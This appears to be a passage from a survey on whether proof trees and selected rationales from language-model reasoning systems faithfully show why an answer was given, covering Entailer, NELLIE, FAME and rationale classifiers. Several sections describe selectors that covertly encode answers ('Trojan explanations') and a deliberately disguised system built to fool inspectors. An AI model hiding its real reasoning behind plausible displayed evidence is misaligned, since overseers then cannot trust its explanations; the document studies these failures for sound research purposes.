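A solver helps most when the problem states all its rules and the difficulty lies in the search or the arithmetic, and does worst when the answer depends on unstated common knowledge. This probably explains the low score on EntailmentBank, whose trees often rely on loose steps like the one about Phobos. GPT-4o also got no sample program for that task, which probably widened the gap, since samples helped it greatly on the puzzles.

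Whether a solver helps depends as much on the model as on the task. On the contracts, the solver route beat direct answering only for Claude and lost for the other four models. In *Intermediate Languages Matter*, Beiser, Penz and Musliu (2025) compared four formal languages on simple logic problems. With the small model Ministral-8B, the best solver result was 100 percent, against 86.6 for chain of thought. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, reached 99.0 percent with chain of thought and 99.8 at best with a solver, but its solver average ranged from 77 to 89 percent depending on the language. Amonkar and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern on scheduling and grid puzzles. Reasoning models, including GPT-5, did worse when translating problems for a solver than when answering directly in 12 of 16 model-task pairings, mostly because they misstated constraints.

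*Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2026) reports that a solver-backed system running on the small GPT-5-nano almost always produced examples that met a written policy. Even the full GPT-5 made noticeable errors on this task by itself.

In *FLARE*, Arakelyan, Minervini and colleagues (2024) keep the formal language but drop the solver. They argue that strict code can't handle questions such as whether all parts of the aloe vera plant taste good. Instead, the language model writes a logic program and then simulates running it. They measure faithfulness by how closely the simulated run matches a real one, so the design no longer guarantees it.

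Wang and colleagues tested the same idea on contracts by giving each model its own formalization and asking it to report the solver's verdict. All five models were more accurate this way than with the real solver, and Claude reached 83.0 percent. But every model sometimes reported verdicts that the solver did not return for the same formalization. The extra accuracy came partly from assumptions that were not in the formalization.

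## The case for a guarantee: searching for a proof of each candidate answer

Other designers leave every statement in English, rather than translating the question for a solver, and search for a proof step by step. A forward search starts from the premises and derives conclusions until one of them answers the question. It can run without being given the question, so that an early answer can't influence it. A backward search starts from a candidate answer and looks for premises that would prove it, so its designers need a different argument that the proof is the reason for the answer.

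### Deriving everything before reading the question

*ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) introduced the puzzles that Creswell and Shanahan later used, along with a system that solves them by forward search. In its iterative version, a language model receives the facts and rules of a puzzle but not the question. It writes one conclusion that follows by a single rule and cites the facts and the rule behind it. A program adds the conclusion to the list of facts and runs the model again, until the model outputs that nothing more follows. The program looks for the statement in question only after this process ends. The answer is true if the list contains the statement, false if it contains the negation, and unknown if it contains neither.

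In one puzzle, the question is whether Charlie is quiet. Charlie is blue and big, and the rules are that blue people are kind, kind people are young, and big, young people are quiet. The model derives that Charlie is kind, then young, then quiet. The program finds the last conclusion on the list and combines the three steps into the proof.

Tafjord and colleagues claim that the proofs from their iterative version "represent actual model decisions (rather than post-hoc rationalizations)". They contrast these with the proofs from their other version, which writes an answer and a whole proof at once. After training on puzzles of up to three steps, that version answered 93.7 percent of five-step puzzles correctly but gave a correct proof for only 35.1 percent. The iterative version scored 98.8 percent on answers and 86.4 percent on proofs.

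The remaining gap of 12 points shows that the iterative version also reached some correct answers with faulty proofs, possibly because the model is given all the facts and rules at every step and can draw a conclusion from one fact while citing another. Selection-Inference prevents this by passing only the selected statements to the inference model, but its selector is given the question, which the iterative model is not.

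Creswell and Shanahan object that ProofWriter can only answer "True", "False" or "Unknown", and that its trace "must be constructed post-hoc". The second objection is weaker than it sounds. The program does assemble the proof after the search, but from steps the model took before the question was looked up. Picking the relevant steps from those already taken is different from picking reasons to support an answer. Creswell and Shanahan also credit ProofWriter with valid reasoning in their own comparison of systems.

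The restriction on answers and the computation needed to derive everything are more serious problems. Tafjord and colleagues concede that their search is "inefficient and unguided". It is feasible because their puzzles have at most 21 conclusions. School science is much bigger. *NELLIE* (Weir, Clark and Van Durme, 2022) uses a collection of about 9,000 facts, which makes roughly 40 million pairs to try at the first step alone. A search on that scale needs guidance, and the obvious guide is the question or its possible answers.

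### Working back from each option

Backward search is an old technique. Weir and colleagues illustrate it with an expert system, a program that reasons from facts and rules written by people. To prove that flu is contagious, the program finds a rule that a disease is contagious if its name is another name for a contagious disease. It then looks for the facts that flu is another name for influenza and that influenza is contagious. If either fact is missing, this attempt fails.

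Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022), in *Entailer*, removed the stored facts. Their system, also called Entailer, uses a language model with 11 billion parameters to write the premises itself. For a multiple-choice question, it works as follows:

1. It turns each option into a statement, the hypothesis. If the question is what a magnet will stick to, one hypothesis is "A magnet will stick to a belt buckle."
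2. The model generates up to six sets of premises that might entail the hypothesis.
3. The same model scores each premise for truth and each set for whether it entails the hypothesis, on a scale from 0 to 1. The system discards any set with a score below 0.5 and keeps the best of the rest.
4. The system treats each premise as a new hypothesis and tries to prove it in the same way, to a depth of three levels. It keeps the extra level only if the proof scores higher than the premise did without one.
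5. It returns the option whose tree has the highest score.

An expert system stops searching when it reaches a stored fact, whereas Entailer stops at a statement that the model scores highly and whose score it can't raise by further proof. Tafjord and colleagues call such statements the model's beliefs, and define a belief as a statement the model answers yes to when asked if it is true.

### How the scores decide

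The proof score of a hypothesis H with premises p₁ to pₙ is:

- s_r(H) = s(p₁) × … × s(pₙ) × s_e

Here s_e is the score for the entailment, and s(p) is the score of a premise p. A premise's score is the larger of its direct score, which is the model's rating of its truth, and its proof score, if it has one.

In the full algorithm, given in the paper's appendix, only the proof score counts for the hypothesis at the root, and every answer needs a tree with at least one step. The direct scores of premises still count. The main text can be read as applying the same rule to the root, in which case an answer could be chosen on the model's direct score without any proof.

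Entailer answered the magnet question with "a belt buckle". Its tree, lightly reworded, appears below with invented scores:

- A belt buckle is sometimes magnetic (0.80) and magnets stick to magnetic metals (0.95). The entailment scores 0.95, so the proof score is 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.72.
- The system then tries to prove that a belt buckle is sometimes magnetic. Its premises are that a belt buckle is made of metal (0.97) and that metal is sometimes magnetic (0.98), and the entailment scores 0.96. The result is 0.91, which replaces the 0.80.
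- The proof score of the hypothesis rises to 0.91 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.82.

Suppose that the tree for a rival option, a paper plate, has the premises that a paper plate is flat (0.98) and that magnets stick to flat things (0.75), with an entailment score of 0.90. Its proof score is 0.66. Suppose also that the model's direct scores happen to favor the paper plate:

| Hypothesis | Direct score | Proof score |
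|---|---|---|
| A magnet will stick to a belt buckle | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| A magnet will stick to a paper plate | 0.85 | 0.66 |

Entailer answers "a belt buckle", while the same model asked directly would answer "a paper plate".

Tafjord and colleagues call the winning tree faithful because the chosen answer is, by definition, the one with the best proof. This comes close to meaning that the displayed reasoning produced the answer, because the trees' scores do determine the choice. But the choice also depends on the other candidates' trees. If the paper plate's tree had scored 0.90, the belt buckle would have lost with the same tree. A complete account of why the system gave its answer would have to include the losing trees too.

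The guarantee also requires that direct scores play no part in the final choice. Tafjord and colleagues tried a combined version that returns whichever answer has the highest confidence, direct or proved. In the example, the paper plate's direct score of 0.85 would beat the belt buckle's proof score of 0.82. On their two question sets, the combined version's answer differed from the best-proved one in 16.8 and 14.2 percent of cases. They acknowledge that this version loses the guarantee, and it was not significantly more accurate.

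### Accuracy and human ratings

The two sets were 500 questions from OpenBookQA, which tests elementary science, and 557 from QuaRTz, which tests how one quantity affects another. Entailer answered 75.2 percent of the OpenBookQA questions and 75.4 percent of the QuaRTz ones correctly. The same model scored 75.2 and 74.1 percent when it answered directly. Answering by proof therefore did not reduce accuracy, though it took about six minutes per question at full depth.

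Building and scoring the trees changed many answers on OpenBookQA, so the trees do not simply follow the direct answers, even though the two methods' scores are identical. Tafjord and colleagues found 51 questions on which the direct answer was right and Entailer's was wrong. If that count comes from the version that scored 75.2 percent, there must be about 51 others on which Entailer was right and the direct answer was wrong, since the totals are equal. The two methods would then have disagreed on roughly a fifth of the questions.

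Six raters from the researchers' own institute compared Entailer's one-step proofs with explanations by Macaw, an earlier question-answering system that writes free-form explanations. They saw 100 pairs, all for correct answers, and did not know that two systems had produced them. They judged that the conclusion clearly followed from the premises in over 70 percent of Entailer's proofs, against 34 percent of Macaw's explanations. They rated about 90 percent of Entailer's premises as correct. They preferred Entailer's proof in 57 percent of pairs and Macaw's explanation in 23 percent.

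In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, these ratings measure plausibility, not faithfulness. Selecting correct answers for rating also favors the system, because the tree for a wrong answer must contain a false premise or a bad step.

### Premises written to fit

Entailer's generator always writes premises that support the hypothesis it is given. While collecting training data, Tafjord and colleagues ran an early version, without the scoring step, on wrong answers to school science questions. It produced a proof of some kind for false hypotheses too. For the hypothesis that a rabbit has six legs, it wrote that a rabbit is an animal and that animals have six legs.

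The generator thus looks for reasons to support any hypothesis it is given, so the result depends on how those reasons are scored. The researchers had crowdworkers label thousands of premises and steps from these bad proofs, then trained the final model on the labels to reject statements such as "animals have six legs".

Scoring can catch a false premise or an invalid step more easily than a premise that repeats the hypothesis. Of the 51 errors, 20 percent involved near-restatements, in trees of the form "X, because X in other words, and something else". If the generator had instead offered the premises that a paper plate is something magnets stick to and that a paper plate is an object, the model would probably give the first premise about the same score as the hypothesis it restates, 0.85. With 0.99 each for the second premise and the entailment, the proof score would be 0.85 × 0.99 × 0.99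 = 0.83, which is higher than the belt buckle's score.

The algorithm excludes the root's direct score, but here nearly the same score reenters through a premise. The tree is still faithful in Tafjord and colleagues' sense because it has the highest score, but it shows a reader only that the model rated the answer as true. The formula even favors such trees, because every uncertain premise lowers the product. A real explanation loses some of its score with each fact it adds, while a restatement and a truism lose almost nothing. Entailer's filters test truth and entailment, but not whether a decomposition adds anything.

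The 51 errors can't show how often a direct answer returns in this way, because Tafjord and colleagues analyzed only cases in which the direct answer was right and Entailer gave a different one. If a restatement carried the direct answer through, the two answers would agree and the question would not be in the sample. One of the published trees for a correct answer comes close to a restatement. Its hypothesis is that an animal can hunt by cracking open a shell, and its premises are that an animal can catch prey by cracking open a shell and that an animal that catches prey hunts it.

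In other errors, the premises were informative but didn't establish the conclusion. One tree concluded that cooking food requires building a fire, because cooking requires heat and fire can heat things. Both premises are true, but the model accepted the step even though a stove can also provide heat. Another tree concluded that seeds are often found inside a strawberry, because seeds are often found inside fruits and a strawberry is a fruit. People typically make loose inferences like this, but this one fails for strawberries. Another third of the errors came from false premises that the model scored as true.

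### A contest between candidates

A defender of Entailer can reply that this is not post-hoc rationalization, because the system has not yet chosen an answer when it generates its premises. Each run of the generator may be one-sided, but Entailer generates reasons for every candidate, the paper plate as well as the belt buckle, and only then compares them. Entailer's answers seem to have differed from the model's direct answers on roughly 100 questions, which supports this reply because the comparison evidently could overturn the model's direct preference.

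Comparing proofs of the candidate answers is fair only if the search finds a decent proof of the right answer when one exists, and often it doesn't. Weir and colleagues examined 136 questions that their own backward-searching system got wrong, and the most common cause was that it had found no proof of the correct option. A wrong answer then wins because the search found no proof of the right one, and a reader who sees only the winning tree won't know that.

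Comparing proofs fairly also requires scores that aren't already biased toward one candidate. In *Language Models with Rationality*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023) used Entailer's model and found that its direct judgments could contradict each other. When given the statements separately, it rated both "giraffes give live birth" and "spiders give live birth" as true, with higher confidence in the one about spiders. Entailer scores each tree separately, so a contradiction between two trees doesn't lower either one's score.

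Their system, REFLEX, puts all the candidates into one network with their premises, their negations and the rules that connect them. A solver then relabels statements as true or false to remove conflicts with the smallest total penalty. Overturning a more confident judgment carries a larger penalty. In the spider example, the solver relabels the claim about spiders as false. On EntailmentBank questions, the conclusion of a rule was labeled true 96.1 percent of the time when its premises were, up from 87.0 percent without the solver. Accuracy hardly changed, at 79.9 percent with the solver and 79.4 percent without it.

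In one REFLEX example, the model rated two statements as true: heating ice melts it, and melting ice leaves a puddle. It also accepted that these statements entail that heating ice leaves a puddle. Yet it directly rated that conclusion as false, so the direct rating wasn't a deduction from these premises. The solver reversed the rating, and REFLEX gave the correct answer because of the premises. The solver can also introduce errors this way. In another example, the model correctly rejected the claim that river deltas always provide fresh water. The solver reversed this because the model was confident that deltas are reservoirs and that reservoirs always provide fresh water.

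Kassner and colleagues limit their guarantee to the system as a whole. They argue that the network accurately represents how REFLEX reached its answer, but they make no claim about how the language model reasons internally. The same limit applies to Entailer. Its tree can explain why the system preferred one option, given the scores, but it doesn't explain the scores.

### Tying the premises to known facts

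NELLIE, a system by Weir and colleagues, greatly limits the premises the model can supply. It also generates premises for each hypothesis, but a branch of the tree can end only at a statement that a fact in the collection entails. Restating the hypothesis doesn't help, because the system still has to prove the restatement. This requirement makes the search much harder. Entailer considers at most a couple of dozen decompositions, while NELLIE has to consider hundreds or thousands to find one that ends in known facts.

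NELLIE answered 71.4 percent of EntailmentBank questions correctly with a 3-billion-parameter model. Entailer scored 73.2 percent with an 11-billion-parameter model but only 48.7 percent with a 3-billion-parameter one. Weir and colleagues inspected 50 proof trees from questions NELLIE answered correctly and found 39 fully acceptable.

However, NELLIE can prove falsehoods from known facts. It proved that planting a tree harms an ecosystem, because planting trees is a human activity and human activity can harm an ecosystem. Both premises are true, but the inference treats a harm that some human activities cause as one that they all cause. With thousands of facts to combine and a loose standard for entailment, a system that searches for a proof of a false conclusion can sometimes find one that uses only true premises.

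Hong and colleagues' system, FAME, combines the two directions of search. It also draws on a fixed collection of facts and builds its trees forward, but it does so once for each option, with the hypothesis given. A small language model, the controller, proposes the next action, which may be to retrieve more facts, combine premises, or stop and output whether the hypothesis is proved. FAME plans ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out actions, scores the partial trees they lead to, and uses the scores to decide which actions to explore next. With the same budget of 30 actions, this method reached 67.7 percent accuracy on a development set, compared with 64.2 percent for beam search and 62.0 percent for Entailer's strategy.

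The score for a partial tree combines the validity of its steps with how well its top conclusion supports the hypothesis. When the researchers scored trees on validity alone, accuracy fell to 52.9 percent. Much of the search's accuracy therefore comes from directing it toward a candidate answer.

Three students rated trees for 50 questions, this time including wrong answers. This comparison used a small version of Entailer with 770 million parameters, the same size as FAME's controller. "Support" means that the conclusion supports the chosen answer, whether or not that answer is right. Hong and colleagues call this "faithful". All figures are percentages.

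| System | Correct facts | Valid steps | Support | Whole tree acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 with chain of thought | 100.0 | 23.2 | 72.0 | 4.0 |
| ChatGPT (December 2022) | 100.0 | 38.3 | 52.0 | 14.0 |
| Entailer (small) | 72.8 | 48.0 | 82.0 | 24.0 |
| FAME | 100.0 | 66.0 | 82.0 | 46.0 |

ChatGPT answered 92 percent of these questions correctly, but only 14 percent of its trees were acceptable throughout, so most of its correct answers came with a faulty tree. FAME's trees were much better, but more than half still had a fault.

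FAME's final choice also depends less on the tree than its design suggests. Half of each option's score comes from the tree, and the other half is the probability that the controller outputs "proved". The controller sees the hypothesis and the candidate premises as well as the tree. In training, whenever the hypothesis was a wrong option, the researchers set the target output to "unproved" at every stage, including before the tree had any steps. The controller could therefore learn to recognize wrong answers from the hypothesis alone. To the extent that it did, half of the score reflects a judgment the controller could have made without a proof.

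## The case against: deciding the answer while choosing the premises

FAME's controller receives the candidate answer and Selection-Inference's selector receives the question, so either could reach an answer before it chooses premises. Critics worked out why this matters by studying a simpler system, a classifier that labels a text using only a few of its words.

### Classifiers that show their words

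Tao Lei, Regina Barzilay and Tommi Jaakkola introduced the design in 2016. A selector reads a whole text, such as a film review, and picks some of its words. A second part, the predictor, receives only those words and outputs a label such as "positive" or "negative". With x for the text and y for the label, the two stages are:

- h = Select(x)
- y = Predict(h ⊙ x)

Here h is the mask, a list of ones and zeros marking which words the selector picked, and h ⊙ x is the text with the other words blanked out.

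The predictor receives only the selected words, so designers conclude that those words produced the label. Jain, Pinter and colleagues make this argument for their own version in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020). *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) repeats it, describing the design as "ensuring that the selected words were responsible for the classification". Creswell and Shanahan make the same argument for an inference model that receives only the selected premises.

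Most of these systems train the selector and the predictor together. The training examples give the right label for each text but don't mark which words matter. Training rewards correct labels and penalizes selecting too many words, so the selector can learn to pick any words that help the predictor output the right label, even if those words aren't evidence for it.

### Trojan explanations

In an example from Jacovi and Goldberg, the selector predicts the label from the whole text, then picks words near the beginning if the label is positive and near the end if it is negative. The predictor learns to use the position of the words and ignore their meaning. The system still meets the usual standard for faithfulness because the predictor received only the selected words. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation, meaning that the selection carries information in a way its readers would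 not expect. The selector could also signal the label by picking commas for one label and periods for another, or by picking text with no evidence for any other label, which leaves one label as the default.

In the clearest demonstration, *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021), Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues trained an existing method in which a selector passes a single pixel from a picture of a handwritten digit to a predictor. The predictor named the digit with 96 percent accuracy. One pixel can't show a digit's shape, so the selector must have recognized the digit and signaled it through its choice of pixel. Jethani and colleagues also prove that training the selector and predictor together favors this outcome. If the input fully determines the label and has at least as many features as there are labels, the best-scoring pair selects at most one feature.

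The signs are harder to interpret in text. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) reports that Lei and colleagues' system, when limited to short selections from beer reviews, tended to pick color words such as "yellow" and "dark-brown". Most reviews of a beer's appearance begin with its color, so the selector could learn to select some colors for good reviews and others for bad ones. The paper treats the color words as a clue to such a code.

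Jacovi and Goldberg looked for codes more directly by training a separate classifier to predict each system's decision from the mask alone, without the words. One of the systems was FRESH, by Jain and colleagues, which trains the selector and predictor separately. The figures are the percentages of decisions the classifier predicted correctly.

| Dataset | Chance | Lei and colleagues' system | FRESH |
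|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 50.0 | 69.1 | 54.2 |
| Elec (product reviews) | 50.0 | 60.8 | 58.4 |
| SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | 50.0 | 59.7 | 52.2 |
| AG News (news topics) | 25.0 | 41.4 | 35.4 |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 33.3 | 33.5 | 38.9 |

They also tried to predict the decisions from simple counts, such as the number of commas, dashes and capital letters. These predictions were more accurate when the counts came from the selected text than from the full text. For Lei and colleagues' system on IMDB, they were 51.2 percent accurate with the full text and 57.8 percent accurate with the selected text.

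Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that the mask experiment shows only that the predictor could use the signal, not that it does. A mask can help predict the label even if the selector isn't deliberately encoding the label. If unhappy reviewers tend to put their verdict at the end, for example, a selector that picks out verdicts will pick later words from negative reviews, and the predictor could still be reading those words for their meaning. The single pixel is stronger evidence because no similar explanation accounts for it.

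Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* how meaningless words can become signals. In one example, which they say they hand-picked, a system judged a beer's appearance positive after selecting only a period. Periods are unrelated to sentiment, but if the selector happens to pick them more often from positive reviews, the predictor learns to treat a period as a positive sign. Further training then rewards the selector for picking more of them.

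To test this, they had a selector pick 10 percent of each review at random. A predictor trained on these selections reached about 95 percent accuracy. A predictor trained on full reviews scored only about 58 percent on the same selections, so they contained little information about sentiment. The first predictor did much worse on new reviews, which suggests that it had learned chance patterns in its training data. This is not a Trojan explanation, because a random selector doesn't encode a verdict. But it shows how readily a predictor will rely on patterns that a selector could use as a code.

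More capable components can make the selections worse. Yuan and Yu (2025), in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, compared selections with the words people had marked as relevant in beer reviews. On a scale where 100 is perfect overlap, a simple recurrent network scored 41.8 and BERT, a language model from 2018, scored 32.0. For 47.7 percent of the test reviews, the BERT system gave the correct label even though it had picked at most a fifth of the marked words and at least 30 percent of its selection was filler such as punctuation and pronouns. BERT is far smaller than current language models, and both parts of these systems were trained together, so the result may not carry over to a large language model that selects whole premises.

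### The dominant selector

A selection can also mislead without any code. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review that calls a film interesting for its history of Iran but is "disappointed" that it is so short. The selector chooses the label "negative" because it associates the word "Iran" with negative reviews. It then passes only the word "disappointed" to the predictor, which outputs "negative". Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would have changed the label to positive, but the user sees only "disappointed", so the model appears only to have given that word too much weight. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a dominant selector.

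In general, "disappointed" is weak evidence of a negative review, because reviewers also write "not disappointed". But if the selector passes the word on only after classifying the review as negative, the word becomes a reliable sign of that label. The predictor can therefore be right to rely on it, even though the selector based its decision on something else.

Their other example is a long, mixed review of a book holder, which one system labels positive after selecting only the word "nice". Given only that word, the predictor could hardly have output anything else. A user who wants to know whether the product's sturdiness affected the label can't tell from the selection, because the selector may have used words that it didn't pass on.

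Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, show how to build such a system deliberately:

1. Train an ordinary classifier that reads the whole text. This is the hidden classifier.
2. Build a selector that runs the hidden classifier and passes on the first word of the text if the verdict is positive, or the first two words if it is negative.
3. Train a predictor to reproduce the verdict from what it receives. It only has to count the words.

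The system should be as accurate as the hidden classifier, which sees the whole input. But its selections would look absurd, so Zheng and colleagues disguise them by having the selector pass on the three most positive words if the verdict is positive and the three most negative if it is negative. They then describe training a single neural network to imitate the hidden classifier and the selector together. An inspector would find an ordinary selector that picks sensible words and an ordinary predictor that reads them.

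The bottleneck between the two parts limits what the predictor receives but not what the selector computes, so the selector can still decide the answer. Communicating a choice between two labels takes one bit, which almost any selection of words can carry. In the first version, the predictor reads the selected words as a code, which makes them a Trojan explanation. In the disguised version, the predictor can respond to the meaning of the words, which makes the selector dominant. Zheng and colleagues conclude that accepting a selection nobody can explain is no different from accepting an unexplained answer.

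Their experiments tested whether people can explain the selections of two ordinary systems trained to rate film reviews. The researchers replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym, such as "story" with "narrative". People checked 100 replacements and judged that 91 left the sentiment unchanged and that the same selected words would still support the label. Among cases where the system's label stayed the same, the selected words changed in 33.5 percent for one system and 22.6 percent for the other. In the less stable system, which was more accurate, over 70 percent of the changes affected words other than the one replaced.

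Graduate students who knew machine learning then studied 10 examples of a system's selections and tried to match selections to the original and altered versions of 20 sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, compared with about 40 expected from guessing.

These results show that the selections are unstable and that people can't predict them, but they don't show that either selector had formed an early answer. A selector with several equally good words to choose from might switch between them after a trivial change, and the label would stay the same because any of those words would support it.

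### Six premises and two answers

The same thing can happen in a proof tree. Suppose the question is whether Ana gets into the museum free, and the context contains six premises:

1. Ana is a student.
2. Every student has a city pass.
3. Everyone with a city pass gets into the museum free.
4. Ana lives outside the city.
5. Everyone who lives outside the city counts as a visitor.
6. No visitor gets into the museum free.

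The first three premises prove that Ana gets in free, and the last three prove that she doesn't. The six can't all be true, but a system that collects premises from several documents, such as an old leaflet and a new price list, may well end up with conflicts like this.

Now suppose the person asking adds that a friend thinks Ana has to pay. The selector forms the early answer "no" and looks for premises that lead to it:

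- From premises 4 and 5, the inference model concludes that Ana counts as a visitor.
- From that conclusion and premise 6, it concludes that Ana does not get into the museum free.

Both steps are valid. The inference model saw neither the question nor the friend's opinion, and the final answer came from its last conclusion. The tree also passes an intervention on any of its premises:

| Change | Answer |
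|---|---|
| None | No |
| In the tree, replace premise 4 with "Ana lives in the city" | Unknown |
| In the tree, replace premise 5 with "Nobody who lives outside the city counts as a visitor" | Unknown |
| In the tree, replace premise 6 with "Every visitor gets into the museum free" | Yes |
| Leave all six premises alone, but have the friend think that Ana gets in free | Yes |

In the last row, the selector forms the early answer "yes" and picks premises 1, 2 and 3. The context is the same and each step is again valid, but the answer is reversed. The premises in each tree were needed to produce its answer, but the friend's opinion determined which tree the system built.

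Lehrer's lawyer would have believed in his client's innocence even without the argument he found, but the system could not have answered "no" without the chain about visitors. A designer can therefore truthfully say that the tree produced the answer. The critic objects that the tree doesn't show why this chain, rather than the other one, reached the inference model. The tree would have looked the same if the selector had compared the two chains and chosen premises 4 to 6 because they came from the newer document. A reader who sees only the tree can't tell whether the reason for the choice was good, or even that there was a choice.

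Jethani and colleagues prove a related result for jointly trained selectors. The best-scoring selector can leave out features that matter only because they determine which other features to use. Their example is troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, in patients with chest pain. If the troponin level is abnormal, heart imaging is the best guide to the risk of death. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. The best-scoring selector selects the imaging or the X-ray and leaves out the troponin level, even though it mattered for every patient. The friend's opinion plays the same role in the museum example, except that it should not have mattered at all.

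The missing chain also makes the answer look more certain than it is. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that an explanation method that starts from the predicted label can make that label look more likely than the full evidence warrants, by omitting features that count against it. Readers of the tree about visitors have no reason to doubt that Ana must pay, but they would if they saw all six premises, because at least one of those must be wrong.

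The example depends on conflicting premises. As in the ProofWriter puzzles, strictly valid steps can't prove opposite answers from consistent premises, but looser steps can. If premise 2 were "students usually have a city pass" and premise 6 were "visitors usually pay", all six premises could be true and each chain would still look reasonable.

### What counts as a leak

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, define the problem exactly. A selection leaks information about the label if knowing that this selector made it changes the probability of the label. With x_S for the selected items and their values, a selector without label leakage satisfies:

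- p(y | x_S) = p(y | x_S, the selector chose S)

In their example, lightly adapted, the label is the sum of two coin tosses, each scored 0 or 1, and the selector shows at most one of them:

| First toss | Second toss | The selector shows | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | First toss: 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | Second toss: 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | Second toss: 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | Nothing | 0 |

Someone who learns only that the first toss was 1 should give equal odds to a sum of 1 and a sum of 2. But this selector shows the first toss only when both are 1, so a predictor trained with it outputs 2 and is always right. Part of the information came from which toss the selector showed.

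Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector leaks no information about the label or the unselected items only if the probability of each selection depends solely on the values of the items in it. Their method enforces this by choosing items one at a time, using only the values of items it has already selected, and never removing an item, so it must make its first choice without seeing any values.

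This condition would rule out the museum selector, but also many good ones. For example, a selector that reads all six premises and picks the three from the newer document violates it, because its choice depends on premises it leaves out. A proof-tree system would also have trouble finding the right premises among thousands if it couldn't read a premise before selecting it.

### Replies from the designers

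Proof-tree systems differ from these classifiers in ways that make codes less likely. They usually select whole sentences, which rules out codes made of commas or isolated color words. The choice of sentences could still carry a message, since two dozen facts form 276 pairs, more than enough to signal one of four options. But the inference model has to write a conclusion, and a reader can check whether it follows from the selected sentences, which isn't possible with a pixel or a period. A coded answer would tend to show up as an invalid step, as the leak in the Gary puzzle did. Selecting whole sentences does not stop a dominant selector, because such a selector passes on real evidence that leads to valid steps.

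Another reply is to train the parts separately, as FRESH does. A first model learns to predict the label from the full text, but the system uses it only to score each word's importance. A simple rule then keeps the highest-scoring words or the highest-scoring unbroken passage, up to a fixed length. A new classifier learns to predict the label from these excerpts alone. On film reviews, it scored 0.94 out of 1, compared with 0.95 for a classifier that read the full text.

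The word-scoring model never receives feedback from the final classifier, so training can't create a shared code between them. This hinders Trojan explanations but may not eliminate them, because the final classifier can still learn any pattern in the excerpts. FRESH's masks predicted its decisions better than chance on all six datasets that Jacovi and Goldberg tried, though usually by a smaller margin than the masks from Lei and colleagues' system. The excerpts do contain evidence that people can use, since people who read only FRESH's unbroken excerpts judged 92 percent of film reviews correctly, compared with 84 percent for random excerpts of the same kind.

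Separate training does not prevent a dominant selector, and FRESH's design nearly creates one. The model that scores the words was trained to predict the label from the whole text, so the excerpts reflect what mattered to that model's earlier prediction. Jain and colleagues concede that their approach "cannot readily say why this specific rationale was selected".

Designers can go further and never train the selector on whether the final answer is right, as Creswell and Shanahan did with Selection-Inference. This removes the reward for both failures. Jacovi and Goldberg specifically criticize systems that train both parts on the final task, and accept that a selector with no access to that task could provide a fair summary. They add that this is hard to achieve and that no system they knew of had done it. Even without that reward, a language model that has read the question may form an early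 answer because it learned the answer in its original training.

The examples used to train a selector can also encourage it to start from an answer. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) examines models trained to write an explanation of a patient's record and then predict a disease. The training explanations were written by a generator that already knew the diagnosis, but the trained model had to write its own without knowing the diagnosis. This training made predictions worse, and one version gave more weight to broad signs of ill health. The paper notes that predicting first and explaining afterward better matches how the explanations were made. Selection-Inference's selector may face a similar mismatch, because it learned from premises chosen by annotators who knew the correct answer. It could imitate their choices by guessing the answer first.

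Training can also produce a model that doesn't use the reasons it displays. In a synthetic test in *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026), a model trained in the ordinary way always gave the right final claim, but its internal representation of the written reasons revealed the right label only 4.7 percent of the time. Replacing that representation changed the claim in 31 percent of cases, compared with 73 to 89 percent for models trained with an added term that tied the reasons to the label. Restricting the answering part of a model to only the reasons is meant to prevent this failure, regardless of how the reasons are selected.

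Other remedies change the predictor. Jethani and colleagues train it on random selections, so it can't learn patterns in what the selector picks. Liu and colleagues add an attacker that searches each text for words or punctuation that make the predictor output the wrong label, such as a period from a negative review, then train the predictor to treat them as uninformative. In one comparison on beer reviews, this raised the overlap between the selected words and the words people had marked from 48.8 to 57.8.

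Both remedies work against codes. They could also weaken a dominant selector, since a predictor that hasn't learned the selector's selection patterns would give "disappointed" only the weight it warrants. They would not help with the museum example, where the inference model already weighs the premises correctly. "Ana does not get into the museum free" follows from premises 4, 5 and 6 regardless of why the selector chose them.

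Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, proposes testing a finished system by rerunning all of it on only the text it selected and seeing whether the answer stays the same. Her example is a system that selects "very" when a review contains "very good" and returns the top score. Given "very" alone, it selects nothing and returns a neutral score, which shows that "good" influenced the first result without being selected. The dominant selector could pass this test, because "disappointed" alone might well lead to a negative label. The museum system would certainly pass, because from premises 4, 5 and 6 alone it can prove only that Ana doesn't get in free.

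The replies therefore work better against codes than against a selector that uses real evidence to support an answer it has already chosen. Critics disagree about how to deal with such a selector. Jacovi and Goldberg would have the system predict first and openly present its selection as evidence for that prediction. Zheng and colleagues want a selector whose choices people can understand to select the evidence before the system predicts.

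## The case for checking the proof and ignoring how it was found

Designers and critics disagree about whether a proof tree led the system to its answer. A third view is that this often doesn't matter, because if the premises are true and every step is valid, the conclusion is true, even if the author guessed it first and worked backward. A colleague who checks the argument of Lehrer's lawyer learns that the client is innocent of the eighth murder, and can be just as certain of this even though the lawyer relied on fortune-telling cards.

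### Discovery and justification

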